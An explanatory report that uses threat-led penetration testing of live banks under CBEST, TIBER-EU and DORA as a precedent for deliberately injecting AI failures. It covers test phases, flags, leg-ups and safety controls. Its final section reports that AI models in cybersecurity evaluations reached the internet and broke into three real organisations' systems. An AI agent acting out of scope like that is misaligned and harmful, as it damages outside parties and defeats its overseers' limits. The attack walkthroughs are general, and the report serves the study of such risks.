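# Threat-led penetration testing of live financial systems as a precedent for injecting AI failures

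## What is threat-led penetration testing, and how does it differ from injecting a fault?

Threat-led penetration testing (TLPT) is a covert, controlled attack on an organisation's live systems, in which hired specialists copy the methods of the real attackers most likely to target it. Live systems, which engineers also call "production" systems, are those serving real customers or markets at the time. The aim is to learn how far a capable intruder would get and whether anyone at the firm would notice. The practice dates from 2014, and banks, insurers, stock exchanges and payment systems now undergo these tests in the UK, the European Union and several other places. A financial authority follows each test.

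Fault injection is a separate practice with its own history, in which engineers deliberately cause a failure in a system to see whether the system and the people who run it can cope. It resembles TLPT in that both involve deliberately attacking a system, or making it fail, while other people may be relying on it. This makes TLPT an interesting precedent. If financial authorities can supervise attacks on live banks, a similar regime might be able to cover deliberate failures of the AI inside live services.

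### What a threat-led test adds to an ordinary one

An ordinary penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a particular piece of technology. For example, a bank that is about to release a mobile app might hire a security firm to attack the app for two weeks. The bank's technical staff know about the test, and at the end they get a list of flaws to fix. The *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the European Central Bank (ECB) handbook for threat-led tests in Europe, says that ordinary tests give a detailed and useful picture of technical weaknesses. However, they often examine one system in isolation, and so miss how a targeted attack on the whole organisation would unfold.

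Real intruders don't stop at the edge of an app. They may telephone the helpdesk and pretend to be an employee, or find a password that someone has left in a spreadsheet, and then spend weeks moving from one machine to the next. So a threat-led test takes the whole firm as its target, including its staff and its procedures. The testers concentrate on whatever supports the firm's critical functions, meaning services whose disruption would seriously harm the firm, its customers or the financial system. (EU law has "critical or important function" for this and the UK regulators have "important business service".)

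The testers also have to model their methods on those of likely attackers. An outside firm, the threat intelligence provider, first studies who might want to attack this particular bank and how they work, then uses this to propose attack scenarios. If a criminal group has been robbing similar banks by posing as a software supplier, the testers may well pose as one too.

The test is also kept secret from the staff who defend the bank. They either see what looks like a genuine intrusion or see nothing, which is also a finding. The attack runs against live systems because a copy would lack most of what matters, such as the real passwords, a forgotten server, and an analyst at the end of a long shift. The Bank of England says it runs the UK tests on the live systems of systemic institutions so that it can accurately assess how well those firms detect and respond to an attack.

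Several parties take part, and their names will recur:

- The control team is the small group inside the tested firm who know of the test and manage it.
- The blue team is the staff, including staff at the firm's suppliers where relevant, who defend the firm and don't know.
- The testers, or red team, carry out the simulated attack.
- The threat intelligence provider supplies the scenarios and stays on hand while the testers work.
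- The authority assigns a test manager, an official who follows the test and approves its main steps.

The roles in the UK are almost the same. In the Bank of England's guide for participating firms, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the control team is called the "control group" and the regulator leads the assessment.

The testers work towards flags, which are targets that the parties agree beforehand, such as the ability to release a payment from the bank's own account. Testers who reach a flag have shown what a real attacker could have done from there. The ECB wants the firm to learn its strengths and weaknesses, and the test has no pass or fail result. The firm then has to fix what the testers found.

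### Where the schemes came from

In June 2013 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the financial system as a whole, recommended a programme to test and improve core financial firms' resilience to cyber attack. The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority started with a questionnaire to the largest banks, investment firms, payment systems, clearing houses and exchanges. In *Managing cyber risk*, a speech to a bankers' conference, Andrew Gracie (2014) explained that this was not enough because the firms were assessing themselves, and the authorities still needed to know how accurate the answers were.

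The Bank's remedy was CBEST, a scheme it launched with industry in May 2014. Gracie, then the Bank's executive director for resolution, presented it formally on 10 June. He said it differed from the tests already on the market because it used intelligence directly from UK government agencies as well as from commercial providers, and because the testers built each test around one firm's likely attackers. The Bank of England (2014) promised workshops after each test, in which the firm would go through the results with the testers and its supervisors. CREST, the industry body that accredits the testers, described CBEST as the first initiative of its type led by any central bank, in a statement that Vigilance Security Magazine reprinted. Participation was voluntary at the start.

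CBEST is still running. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), a yearly digest of findings for the sector, draws on 13 assessments. In 2024 the regulators added a sister scheme, STAR-FS, for a wider range of firms.

On 2 May 2018, four years after CBEST, the ECB (2018) published TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming), the first Europe-wide framework for such tests. It was intended partly to make testing easier for firms that answer to authorities in several countries. Use was voluntary, and authorities and firms decided for themselves if and when to test. By September 2024, according to the ECB's *Adopting TIBER-EU will help fulfil DORA requirements* (2024), 16 countries had implemented the framework and firms had completed more than 100 tests.

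DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, made threat-led penetration testing (TLPT) a legal duty for firms that authorities select. It entered into force on 16 January 2023 and has applied since 17 January 2025. Article 3, reprinted in *Chapter I* by the law firm Hannes Snellman, defines TLPT as a framework that mimics real attackers and delivers a "controlled, bespoke, intelligence-led (red team) test" of a firm's critical live production systems. Article 26, reproduced in Springlex's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), requires the selected firms to run such a test at least every three years, although authorities can ask for more or less frequent tests. Article 27, reprinted in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IV*, allows firms to use only testers "of the highest suitability and reputability".

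The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), a later act, sets out the detailed rules for these tests. The Commission modelled it on TIBER-EU, adopted it in February 2025 and published it on 18 June, and it took effect on 8 July. The ECB rewrote TIBER-EU in January 2025 to fit DORA and announced the changes the following month in *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA* (2025). One change renamed the "White Team" the control team, so older documents use the earlier name. The testing process is now the same under TIBER-EU and DORA, so a firm that completes a TIBER-EU test also satisfies DORA, provided it meets its authority's formal requirements.

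Hong Kong and Australia have similar schemes. Hong Kong has iCAST, which banks must run if they aim for the intermediate or advanced level of the monetary authority's maturity scale, according to CREST's *iCAST*. Australia has CORIE, which the Council of Financial Regulators' *Cyber Security* page dates to December 2020.

### What it means to inject a fault

Fault injection comes from reliability engineering, the work of keeping a system going when parts of it break. Code that handles failures is hard to test because it rarely runs in normal operation. A backup server that has never had to take over may fail when it is needed. So engineers cause faults deliberately. In hardware, they force a wrong voltage onto a chip's pin. In software, they corrupt a value in memory, make a disk return an error, or delay a message between two machines. They state beforehand what should happen, cause the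 fault, watch how the system responds, and then remove the fault.

Fault injection was mostly laboratory work for a long time, and Netflix did a lot to bring it into live services. Around 2010 its engineers wrote Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off the company's own servers at random during working hours, while customers are watching films. If the engineers have built the service well, the other servers pick up the load and viewers notice nothing. If they haven't, they find out while staff are at work and can respond.

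A server that is off is easy to notice, but an AI component can fail in a way that is much harder to see, because it can keep running normally while giving wrong answers.

Suppose a bank uses a model to score every card payment for fraud and block suspicious ones. In this invented example, the bank handles a million payments a day, 1,000 of them fraudulent. The model normally blocks 2,800 payments a day, of which 700 are fraudulent and 2,100 are legitimate. Then a supplier changes the format of a data field, so the merchant's country arrives blank and the model becomes less accurate. It still blocks 2,800 payments a day, but only 100 of them are fraudulent.

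The model still answers every request within a few hundredths of a second and returns a well-formed score, so the dashboard that tracks speed and errors stays green. The number of blocked payments hasn't changed either, because each day the model misses 600 more frauds and turns away 600 more honest customers. The bank learns of the missed frauds when people read their statements and complain, which can take weeks. If the model had crashed, the payment system would have received no score, an alarm would have gone off, and the bank could have switched to simpler rules within minutes, so in this example a crash would have cost less.

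AI failure injection means deliberately causing a failure of this kind, or a simpler one such as no answer at all, and watching what follows. The wrong-answer case matters most here because it is the hardest test of the people and checks around the model.

There was no attacker in that story. Gracie told the bankers in 2014 that cyber risk "is not a game against nature", in that criminals and hostile states have motives and fires and floods don't. Threat-led testing relies on that distinction because its scenarios start from an attacker's goals. If the cause is a blank data field, a threat intelligence provider has nobody to study. Some AI failures are deliberate, since an intruder could tamper with the same field, but a regime that covered only those would miss supplier updates, format changes and shifts in how customers behave.

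### Showing that harm is possible, and causing a fault

A threat-led test could come close to disrupting the fraud model. Its flag might be the ability to alter the data that feeds the model. The testers would break in, gain that ability, record proof and stop. The bank would then know that a criminal could have corrupted its fraud screening, and whether the blue team spotted the intruders along the way. It still wouldn't know how long anyone would take to notice bad scores, or whether the switch to simpler rules works on a busy Friday. To learn that in the live service, someone has to make the scores bad while real payments depend on them.

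The European Commission's rules prohibit testers from "intentionally compromising the continuity of critical or important functions". A tester may therefore show that an attacker could sabotage the payment system, but only without deliberately interrupting the service.

Threat-led tests can still do harm. Testers deceive real employees and plant real malware, and the Commission warns that a test could crash a critical system or lose, alter or disclose data. The authorities accept that risk, and their acceptance is the most useful part of the precedent for anyone who wants to inject AI failures. But they accept it as the risk of an accident, and a perfect threat-led test would disturb no customers. A fault injection always includes a fault, and careful preparation can only make it smaller or shorter, or direct it somewhere less dangerous.

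A fault doesn't always cause harm, though. When Netflix turns off a server and the film keeps playing, nobody is harmed. The bank's bad scores might also harm nobody if a second check behind the model caught the same frauds. But engineers run the experiment because they don't know whether the fault will cause harm, even if they have good reasons to expect that it won't.

The Commission's ban also fits this case awkwardly, because it seems aimed at outages, and a fraud model that keeps running but gives wrong answers is a different sort of failure. Read literally, "continuity" concerns whether a service stops, so such a model has not interrupted anything. Still, it is hard to imagine a supervisor accepting that reading from a bank that had deliberately let stolen money through.

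## How does a test run from notification to closure?

A test under DORA can easily take more than a year, and the testers spend only about three months of it attacking. The rest goes on planning, hiring, studying likely attackers and working through the results. Osterby Bank, an invented large eurozone bank, serves as the example here. Its test covers the instant-payment service, which lets customers send money that arrives within seconds at any hour. The deadlines come from the European Commission's detailed rules for DORA tests, and the ECB's TIBER-EU handbook and guides usually fill any gaps in those rules.

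### Preparing the test

The ECB is responsible for these tests at the banks it classes as significant, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide* (2025). Osterby is one of these banks, so its test begins when the ECB writes to a contact there on 1 March. The ECB assigns a test manager and at least one alternate, and two deadlines start to run.

By 1 June, three months after the letter, Osterby has to send in its initiation documents. These contain a rough project plan, contact details for the control team lead, the secure channels everyone will use, and a code name for the test. The bank also states whether it wants outside testers, its own staff or both. Once the ECB has accepted the documents, the control team lead chooses the rest of the team.

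By 1 September, six months after the letter, the bank has to submit its scope, which lists all its critical functions and explains why each is or isn't in the test. The Commission tells firms to consider how much a function matters to the financial sector and to their own daily business, how easily another provider could replace it, and who else depends on it. Osterby picks instant payments partly because several smaller banks route their payments through Osterby, so an outage would affect them too. A real bank would probably include more functions, and the ECB suggests a maximum of ten. Osterby's board and then the ECB have to approve the scope.

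Meanwhile, the bank hires a threat intelligence provider and testers. It can't move on to the testing phase until both are under contract, and the ECB can object to either. The ECB advises firms to start hiring as early as they can, because a slow contract delays everything after it.

### Setting the flags

Under TIBER-EU, the control team sets at least one flag for each system in scope. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Document Guidance* (2025) has the team start with the critical function, identify the systems that support it, and then identify the harm an attacker could do in each system. Security specialists sort that harm into three kinds. Loss of availability means the service stops or slows down. Loss of integrity means someone has changed data or instructions, so the service may keep running but do the wrong thing. Loss of confidentiality means someone has seen or copied information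 without authorization.

For each flag the team records the kind of harm and what the testers have to do to prove it. Osterby's flags might be:

- **The payment gateway, which connects Osterby to other banks (availability):** reach a position from which the testers could stop all outgoing payments.
- **The store of payment instructions (integrity):** change the destination of a one-euro payment between two of the bank's own accounts.
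- **The fraud-scoring model (integrity):** gain the ability to alter the data that feeds it.
- **The customer records (confidentiality):** copy a file of dummy records that the control team has planted among the real ones.

The ECB's worked example concerns transfers between banks over SWIFT, the network they use to send each other payment messages. One flag requires testers to show that they can disrupt the bank's SWIFT infrastructure. Another requires them to "demonstrate the theft of funds" by changing account details, which leaves open whether any money has to move. The flag's writer should settle that beforehand, as Osterby does by limiting the testers to one euro of the bank's own money. An availability flag, like the first one, is harder to make harmless because stopping the gateway even briefly would delay real customers' payments, so the testers only have to show that they could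 stop it.

Flags can change as the bank learns more about its likely attackers, and even during the attack, if the control team lead and the test manager both agree.

### Choosing the scenarios

The threat intelligence provider starts work in mid-September, after the ECB has approved the scope. The Commission expects this stage to take about four weeks, and the ECB allows four to six. The provider studies Osterby as an outsider would. It looks for leaked staff passwords, web addresses that resemble the bank's, software with known security flaws, revealing posts by employees, and information about the bank that criminals are selling.

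Osterby also helps the provider by sharing an overview of its systems and details of recent attacks. The ECB argues that this is fair because real attackers may have months to prepare and can ignore the law, while the provider has a few weeks and must obey it. It wants firms to share only what an advanced attacker could have found with more time.

The provider must then work out who would attack this bank and why. The sample attackers in the ECB's *TIBER-EU Targeted Threat Intelligence Report Guidance* (2025) include criminal groups that want to make fraudulent transfers or sell personal data, and a state-backed group ordered to find a way into European payment firms so that it can shut them down if political tensions rise. The provider must also explain which attackers it has left out.

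From this, the provider draws up a longlist, which the ECB expects to contain at least six scenarios. The control team lead picks at least three, after considering the provider's recommendations, the test manager's views and which scenarios the testers think are feasible. One of the three or more chosen may be a more speculative "scenario-X". The ECB also suggests considering how much noise each scenario will make, because that can affect the order in which the testers run them. A loud early attack might put the defenders on alert for the later ones.

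Osterby ends up with a criminal group that wants to redirect payments, a state-backed group that wants to be able to stop them, and a different criminal group that wants customer records. This spread is deliberate, because the ECB requires at least one scenario each for loss of integrity, availability and confidentiality. The Commission has the same rule for DORA tests.

The ECB doesn't explain the requirement, but Osterby's case suggests a reason. If the gateway stops, customers and technical staff know within minutes. If criminals redirect payments, the gateway keeps working, and the bank finds out from customers who complain or from accountants whose totals don't match. If someone copies the customer records, the systems and data are unaffected, and the bank may find out only when the records turn up for sale. Different staff, using different tools, would have to notice each of these.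 A bank that tested only for payment theft would learn little about how it copes with an outage or a leak. The fraud model's bad scores after a format change were closest to a loss of integrity.

### In, through and out

Once the ECB has approved the intelligence report, the testers write their plan, which the ECB expects to take two to three weeks. For each scenario, they describe the attacker they are imitating, its motives, the flags, the expected route, and the techniques they may and may not use. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) also recommends a detailed timeline, so that the control team can point out awkward dates such as freeze periods or the preparation of quarterly accounts.

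Osterby forbids changes to its payment systems over the Christmas fortnight. The attack therefore runs for 14 weeks, from 2 November to 8 February, two more than the legal minimum. Writing the plan and the report doesn't count towards that minimum. The scenarios can run one after another or at the same time, but the ECB wants them to be independent. The control team and the ECB approve the plan before the attack begins.

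The testers have to schedule each attack in three parts, which the Commission calls "in, through and out". Take the criminals who want to redirect payments:

1. **In.** The testers register a web address that differs by one letter from that of a real supplier. They email someone in the payments department from it, and that person opens the attached file. The testers now control a laptop.
2. **Through.** The laptop is little use in itself, so they search it for saved passwords, take over a more powerful account and move from machine to machine until they reach the payment instructions. There they change the destination of the one-euro payment.
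3. **Out.** They withdraw from the bank's systems as a thief would, which gives the blue team one more chance to notice them.

The ECB requires testers to complete all three parts for every scenario, even when they run several at once. They also log everything they do.

The ECB expects the testers to adapt the plan if one way in fails, such as an email, and look for another, as a real attacker would. The testers report to the control team and the test manager at least once a week, and the ECB strongly recommends daily contact, especially at critical points. The control team lead can suspend the test if something goes badly wrong. The attack phase ends when the control team, the testers, the provider and the test manager agree to end it.

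### Leg-ups

Suppose Osterby's staff are good at spotting fake emails, and after five weeks the testers still haven't broken into a laptop. A real gang could keep trying for a year, but the testers have only nine weeks left. If they spend them all on emails, the bank won't learn what happens after someone gets in. So the control team can give them a leg-up, such as the laptop and account of an ordinary employee in the payments department.

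The Commission defines a leg-up as help for testers who can't advance on their own and have no other reasonable way forward. Most leg-ups are planned in advance. For each one, the testers write down what it consists of, who grants it, by what date and how to ask for it. If they haven't reached the relevant milestone by then, the control team can hand it over. The control team has to prepare the leg-up beforehand, since a new account that appears overnight could raise an alarm. Both the control team and the test manager must approve any added or changed leg-up. The testers list every leg-up in their report, so its readers will know that Osterby's defences against fake emails held.

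The ECB says in its handbook that the control team shouldn't help the testers by giving them direct access to a flag or by switching off security controls. The handbook gives no reason, but one follows from the purpose of a leg-up, which is to let the testers skip a stage and attempt the next one. If the control team gave them the right to change payment instructions, the test would show only that people with that right can use it, not whether an intruder could have got that far or whether the blue team would have noticed. Switching off an alarm has the same effect, because the alarm is part of what the bank is trying to test.

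Engineers who inject a fault don't need to find a way into the system, so they start at the point where the ECB's rule stops the control team. A scheme for injecting AI failures would therefore have to allow the shortcut that the ECB forbids, because it would measure something different from what a penetration test measures.

### After the attack

When the attack ends on 8 February, the control team lead tells the blue team that there has been a test. The testers then have four weeks, until 8 March, to deliver their report. It covers the flags they reached and missed, the routes that worked and failed, and the weaknesses they found, with causes and suggested fixes.

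The blue team also writes a report, which lists each step of the testers' attack alongside what the blue team detected, with log entries as evidence. The report is due by 19 April, ten weeks after the attack ends. The two teams must also hold two joint exercises by then, and the ECB recommends that the blue team largely finish its report first. So if the testers take their full four weeks to write their report, the blue team has less than six weeks to reconstruct three months of activity.

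In the replay, the testers and the defenders go through the timeline together. The testers might explain that they logged in to a payments server at 2.14 one morning with a contractor's account. An analyst might then find that an alert did go off, but a colleague closed it because the contractor often worked nights. Neither team could have worked this out alone. The testers also describe what else they could have achieved with more time.

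Purple teaming comes next. A&O Shearman's *European Central Bank updates TIBER-EU framework to align with DORA RTS* notes that the ECB made it compulsory in its 2025 rewrite of TIBER-EU. The teams choose topics together, such as a weakness the test exposed or something the testers never got to try. They may just talk a scenario through, or they may go back to the live systems, where the Commission allows them to explore new scenarios and revisit ones the testers couldn't finish. At Osterby they could change the alert rule for contractors' accounts and have the testers log in again to see whether the new rule works.

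The ECB's list of possible topics also includes business continuity exercises, in which a firm rehearses how to keep going when a service fails. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) lists a clearer view of the consequences of an attack, including how long recovery would take, as one benefit of purple teaming. Osterby could use the exercise to work through what would have happened if the testers had stopped the gateway on payday. That comes closer to fault injection than anything in the covert phase. But everyone involved would know about the exercise, so it couldn't show how long the staff would take to notice a real failure.

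The ECB then checks that both reports are complete. If it confirms this to Osterby on 3 May, the bank has eight weeks, until 28 June, to submit a summary of the findings and a plan for fixing them. That deadline is almost sixteen months after the first letter. The ECB issues its attestation after it has approved the summary and the plan.

### How CBEST compares

The Bank of England divides a CBEST test into four phases, which it calls initiation, threat intelligence, penetration testing and closure.

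| Stage | DORA | TIBER-EU | CBEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | First documents within 3 months of notification, scope within 6 | Same | About 6 weeks |
| Threat intelligence | About 4 weeks | 4 to 6 weeks | About 10 weeks |
| Test plan | No set time | 2 to 3 weeks | Draft during threat intelligence, final version during penetration testing |
| Attack | At least 12 weeks | At least 12 weeks | About 14 weeks, including final planning and review |
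| Testers' report | Within 4 weeks of the attack's end | Same | Draft generally within 2 weeks |
| Defenders' report, replay and purple teaming | Within 10 weeks of the attack's end | Same | Capability assessments and a review workshop instead |
| Summary and plan for fixes | Within 8 weeks of the authority accepting both reports | Same | Closure phase of about 4 weeks, for the plan for fixes |

The CBEST figures are rough guides, and the Bank warns firms not to treat them as a fixed plan. They add up to 34 weeks, or just under eight months, but the Bank puts the average project at 9 to 12 months. It doesn't explain the difference. Slow contracting is a likely cause, since the Bank says the length of the first phase depends mainly on how quickly the firm can contract its providers.

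CBEST and TIBER-EU take similar amounts of time to gather threat intelligence and plan the test. CBEST's threat intelligence phase seems far longer because it includes more work. The provider writes one report on how the firm looks to an attacker and another on who the attackers are likely to be. The testers draft their plan at the same time, and the regulator holds a three-hour workshop to comment on the intelligence and review the draft plan. Under TIBER-EU, the intelligence and the test plan together take six to nine weeks.

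The choice of target differs more. In a CBEST test the regulator identifies the business services to test, and the firm then proposes the systems that support them. They agree on the harms that the testers will aim at, which CBEST calls "compromise actions". In the EU the firm selects the functions and the authority approves them. If Osterby were British, it would have less room to steer the test away from a service it was worried about, although an EU authority can also refuse to approve a scope. Leg-ups work in much the same way in both. The Bank calls the practice "de-chaining", and the firm has to agree it with the regulator.

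The Bank's process has no replay or purple teaming stage after the attack, though a firm can organise its own. The testers interview the defenders and assess how well the firm detects and responds to attacks. The threat intelligence provider does the same for the firm's own intelligence team. The firm can't vet either assessment before the regulator sees it. The control group, the regulator, the testers and the provider then meet to review the results, but the Bank doesn't list the defenders as attendees. CBEST seems to put more weight on giving the regulator an independent judgement of the firm, whereas the EU schemes reserve time for the defenders to learn from the testers.

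## How do testers attack live systems without disrupting them?

A tester who types the wrong command on a payment server can stop payments just as a criminal can. The authorities can't eliminate this risk while tests run on live systems, so they require the bank to reduce it through a series of controls. The ECB holds the bank responsible for the remaining risk.

### What could go wrong

Testers could cause some of the harm directly. Scanning software can crash an old server by sending it requests it can't handle. A badly written tool can use so much of a machine's capacity that customers can't get through, which engineers call a denial of service. Testers can also corrupt data by mistake, or copy real customer records and lose control of the copy.

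A test could also cause harm after it ends. Suppose Osterby's testers hide a way back into the payment network and forget to remove it. A criminal who finds it later can use it too. The European Commission lists "incomplete restoration" of the affected systems among the risks that firms must manage.

The defenders, known as the blue team, can do damage as well. An analyst who sees an intruder on a payment server may follow her training and switch the server off, which stops payments even though the testers haven't touched them. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) lists the blue team shutting down critical servers as an example of an uncontrolled escalation. Limits on the testers can't prevent this, because the analyst doesn't know there is a test.

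The Commission describes these dangers as possibilities and gives no figures for how often tests have caused them. Public reports probably wouldn't show this either, because tests are confidential and a bank whose payments failed during one would have good reason to announce a technical fault without giving the cause. The authorities require the controls below, but it is hard to judge from outside how well they work.

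### The risk assessment

Article 5 of the Commission's rules requires the control team to assess the risks during the preparation phase. The team has to consider at least six kinds:

- outside providers gaining access to sensitive information
- a breach of the rules that costs the bank its attestation, for example because someone leaked the test
- an incident that escalates into a crisis
- interruptions or corrupted data caused by the testers
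- interruptions or corrupted data caused by the blue team
- incomplete restoration

The assessment also has to cover effects on the financial sector and financial stability, both nationally and across the EU. If Osterby's gateway failed on a Tuesday night, a few customers might wait an hour for their money. If it failed on payday, it would also hold up payments for the smaller banks that route them through Osterby. The control team might therefore keep testers away from the gateway during the last week of each month.

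The control team must review these effects throughout the test because it knows very little at the start. In the summer, Osterby's team knows only which systems are in scope. In October, the intelligence report shows that one scenario leads to the gateway's control panel. A couple of weeks later, the testers' plan shows a route through an old file server that nobody has dared to restart for four years. The ECB expects the team to update its risk controls after each of these documents.

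The control team must consult the test manager on the risk assessment before the testing phase starts, which for Osterby means by mid-September. If the authority thinks the measures are inadequate, the team must revise them. The Commission adds that in some cases it may be appropriate for the bank's board to approve the measures.

CBEST leaves more of this to the firm. The control group can keep its risk assessment in an internal project document, which the Bank of England doesn't need to see but can ask for. However, the testers must also write their own risk management plan, which the regulator receives with the final test plan.

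### Before the attack

The ECB wants firms to check, before any testing, that they can back up and restore the systems in scope. At Osterby, this means finding out how old the latest copy of the payment instructions is likely to be and how long it takes to load. If the bank copies them every midnight and a tester corrupts them at four in the afternoon, a restore would lose sixteen hours of instructions. Restoring a backup also can't recall instant payments that have already left the bank. Backups protect the bank's records better than its customers' money, so avoiding mistakes matters more when testing payments.

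The risk of disruption is one reason the rules on who can do the work are strict. Under Article 7 of the Commission's rules, an outside red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience of penetration testing and red teaming, and at least two other testers with two years each. Between them, they must have worked on at least five earlier assignments. Their company must supply five references and have professional indemnity insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. If the bank uses its own staff instead, they must have worked for the bank, or for a technology supplier in the same group, for the past twelve months.

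The ECB's *TIBER-EU Guidance for Service Provider Procurement* (2025) describes these requirements as deliberately strict, because inexperienced testers could harm the bank. It also warns firms not to rely on certificates alone, since some exams are entirely multiple-choice and others are unsupervised, so a candidate could get help from a colleague. The ECB suggests asking testers for evidence that they have simulated advanced attacks on live core financial systems, and asking how they make sure their methods of breaking in are safe. Those questions seem more useful than counting years of experience, since someone could spend five years attacking websites and never touch a payment system.

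In exceptional circumstances, a firm that can't find providers that meet all the requirements can hire others, provided it takes steps to reduce the extra risk and records those steps. The test manager can still object.

In the UK, the Bank of England accredits the testing companies. Each must employ people with particular certificates, including one that covers managing risks to operational systems during a test. The Bank also reminds testers to get permission for every system in scope, because testing without it could break the Computer Misuse Act, the UK's law against hacking.

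The testers' plan then sets out the controls for each scenario. The ECB asks the testers to give the control team and the test manager, as far as they can, a list of the web addresses, emails and file fingerprints they will use. The control team can then check any alarm against the list, and activity that doesn't match might be a real attack. The testers also have to explain how they will protect their own equipment, because for a few months it will hold the bank's passwords and details of its weaknesses.

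### What testers may never do

Article 7 also bans the testers and the threat intelligence provider from five things:

- destroying the firm's or its suppliers' equipment without authorisation
- modifying information or systems in an uncontrolled way
- intentionally compromising the continuity of critical or important functions
- including out-of-scope systems without authorisation
- disclosing the results without authorisation

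The ECB tells firms to put these bans in the contract, along with bans on blackmail, threats and bribes. A real gang might well bribe someone in the payments department, so the authorities are deliberately giving up some realism.

Four of the five bans allow exceptions. Testers can destroy a machine, add a system or share a result if the right person agrees, and they can change data if they keep the change under control. The ban on compromising continuity has no such exception, so as written, neither the control team nor the test manager can give permission to stop a critical function. The ban covers only intentional acts, so a tester who crashes the gateway by accident hasn't broken it, though the bank may have a claim for negligence.

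The rule on modification is therefore a smaller obstacle to injecting a fault than the rule on continuity. Testers could feed Osterby's fraud model bad data and keep the change fully under control, but they would still need to be sure that no critical function suffered.

### Proving it without doing it

To capture Osterby's flag for the payment gateway, the testers must show that they could stop all outgoing payments.

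1. In January, the testers take over the account of an engineer who maintains the gateway. From there they can see the control panel, which includes a command to stop payments.
2. Before going further, they call the control team lead. The ECB expects testers to need this sort of urgent contact, for example before they advance to a flag. The lead checks that it is a quiet night and that someone on the control team is watching the gateway.
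3. The testers record which permissions the account has. They then create an empty file, with a name agreed in advance, in a folder that only the gateway's administrators can change.
4. The control team finds the file, which proves that the testers were there with an administrator's rights. The testers delete it and leave. They never send the command.

This is good evidence, but the command might have required a second engineer's approval, which the recorded permissions might not show. The control team could reduce the doubt by having the testers send the command to a test copy of the gateway. But no other banks are connected to the copy, so it can't show how quickly the smaller banks' payments would pile up, or whether the standby gateway would take over under a real load.

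The one-euro payment allows a more complete proof. The testers redirect it to a third account, which also belongs to the bank, and touch nothing else. If the euro arrives there, they have carried out the whole fraud on a small scale, and Osterby knows that none of its checks caught the change. The result might not hold for larger sums, because a check could apply only to payments above, say, €10,000.

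Testers can prove more about altering payments than about stopping them, because they can't stop a shared gateway for just one customer. Injecting bad scores from a fraud model is more like altering payments, since a bank could first try the scores on a few payments of its own.

The Bank of England allows the same approach for destructive attacks in CBEST, where testers can proceed to "a position from which a destructive attack could be executed" and stop there. The Bank admits that this has less impact than a full test. It also says that some scenarios may be beyond a CBEST test, such as physical attacks and attempts to flood a service with traffic from many machines at once. It suggests that firms explore these outside CBEST, and testers raise them again at the final review to give firms a chance to involve the staff who plan for outages.

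Under CBEST's minimum criteria, the Bank requires live systems for the rest of the test unless there are "legal or ethical restraints". A firm would struggle to use that exception just because it feared a crash, although a serious risk to customers would presumably count as an ethical reason. The Commission's detailed rules have no similar exception.

### Who can stop the test

According to the ECB, the control team can order a temporary or complete halt at any time if it is worried about damage to a system. The Commission's rules let the control team lead suspend the test in exceptional circumstances, when the test could affect data, damage assets or disrupt critical functions at the bank, its suppliers, the firms it deals with or in the wider financial sector. In CBEST, the control group can order a temporary halt for similar reasons.

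Suppose that on 10 December Osterby's testers are searching a server for saved passwords, and payments that normally take two seconds start to take eight. The lead tells the testers to stop and compares their log with the server's records. The search was the cause, so the testers resume the next night at a slower pace. This works only if someone is available to respond. The ECB estimates that the lead spends 10 to 30 hours a week on the test during the red team phase, and the other members 8 to 16 hours each. It also says the lead should have a deputy available at all times.

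Halting the testers doesn't undo what the bank's defenders (the blue team) have already done. If an analyst has switched off a payment server, the bank still has to restore it. The testers therefore watch the blue team and tell the control team if the blue team seems to have detected them, which may give the control team time to contain any escalation.

The ECB mentions the discovery of a real break-in as a reason to suspend a test. If the testers find a critical weakness, the control team may start fixing it during the test, in close consultation with the test manager. This could penalise testers for being honest, because they would lose the route they had just found. CBEST addresses this problem when the threat intelligence provider reports the weakness. The firm can fix it, and the Bank of England then lets the testers simulate it as if it were still there.

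If the test can't continue in secret, the bank has one more option. As a last resort, the testers and the blue team can carry on together in what the Commission calls a limited purple teaming exercise. It suggests three methods:

- In catch-and-release, the defenders catch the testers and then let them continue.
- In war gaming, the teams play through a more complex scenario to test strategic decisions.
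- In a collaborative proof of concept, they check a particular security measure together.

The time counts towards the twelve-week minimum, so the bank doesn't have to start again.

Under the Commission's rules, the control team lead can suspend the test without the authority's approval, but needs that approval before switching to this open format. The Commission doesn't explain the difference. A likely reason is that a delay in stopping could harm customers, while a bank free to switch formats might do so as soon as the covert test became embarrassing.

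### Cleaning up

Testers also have to be able to turn off their own tools. The Commission in effect requires kill switches "by scope and date". A scope switch stops a tool from running on any machine outside the agreed list, and a date switch stops it from working after a set day. The Commission lists these switches among the steps for the end of a test, but testers have to build them in from the beginning because limits are hard to add once a program has spread to a supplier's network.

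After the attack, the testers shut down the channels they used to control the bank's machines and remove their malware and backdoors. They tell the bank which accounts they took over and securely delete the passwords they collected. Osterby backed up its systems every night from November to February, and some of those backups contain the testers' malware. If the bank restores one of them next summer after an unrelated failure, the malware comes back, so the Commission also requires procedures for future restores.

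The ECB would prefer testers to clean up only after the replay and purple teaming, presumably because the two teams may need the same tools and access to repeat what happened. At Osterby those exercises can run until 19 April. Tools set to expire on 8 February may be gone before the testers can demonstrate them, but an April expiry would leave hidden entrances in the bank's systems for longer. The ECB also tells teams to review the risk controls before purple teaming and adapt them if necessary, because the new scenarios may be more elaborate than the original ones.

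### When AI testers went out of scope

All of these controls depend on testers knowing which system they are in and being able to hold back. A testing company might want to use AI agents, which are AI models that carry out computer tasks by themselves, but several events in 2026 suggest that keeping them within scope would be difficult.

AI companies test how well their models can hack by having them attack practice targets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reports that its Claude models reached the internet during three such tests and broke into the real systems of three organisations. In September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic explained that it had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. As is standard for such tests,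 the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released versions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate independently.

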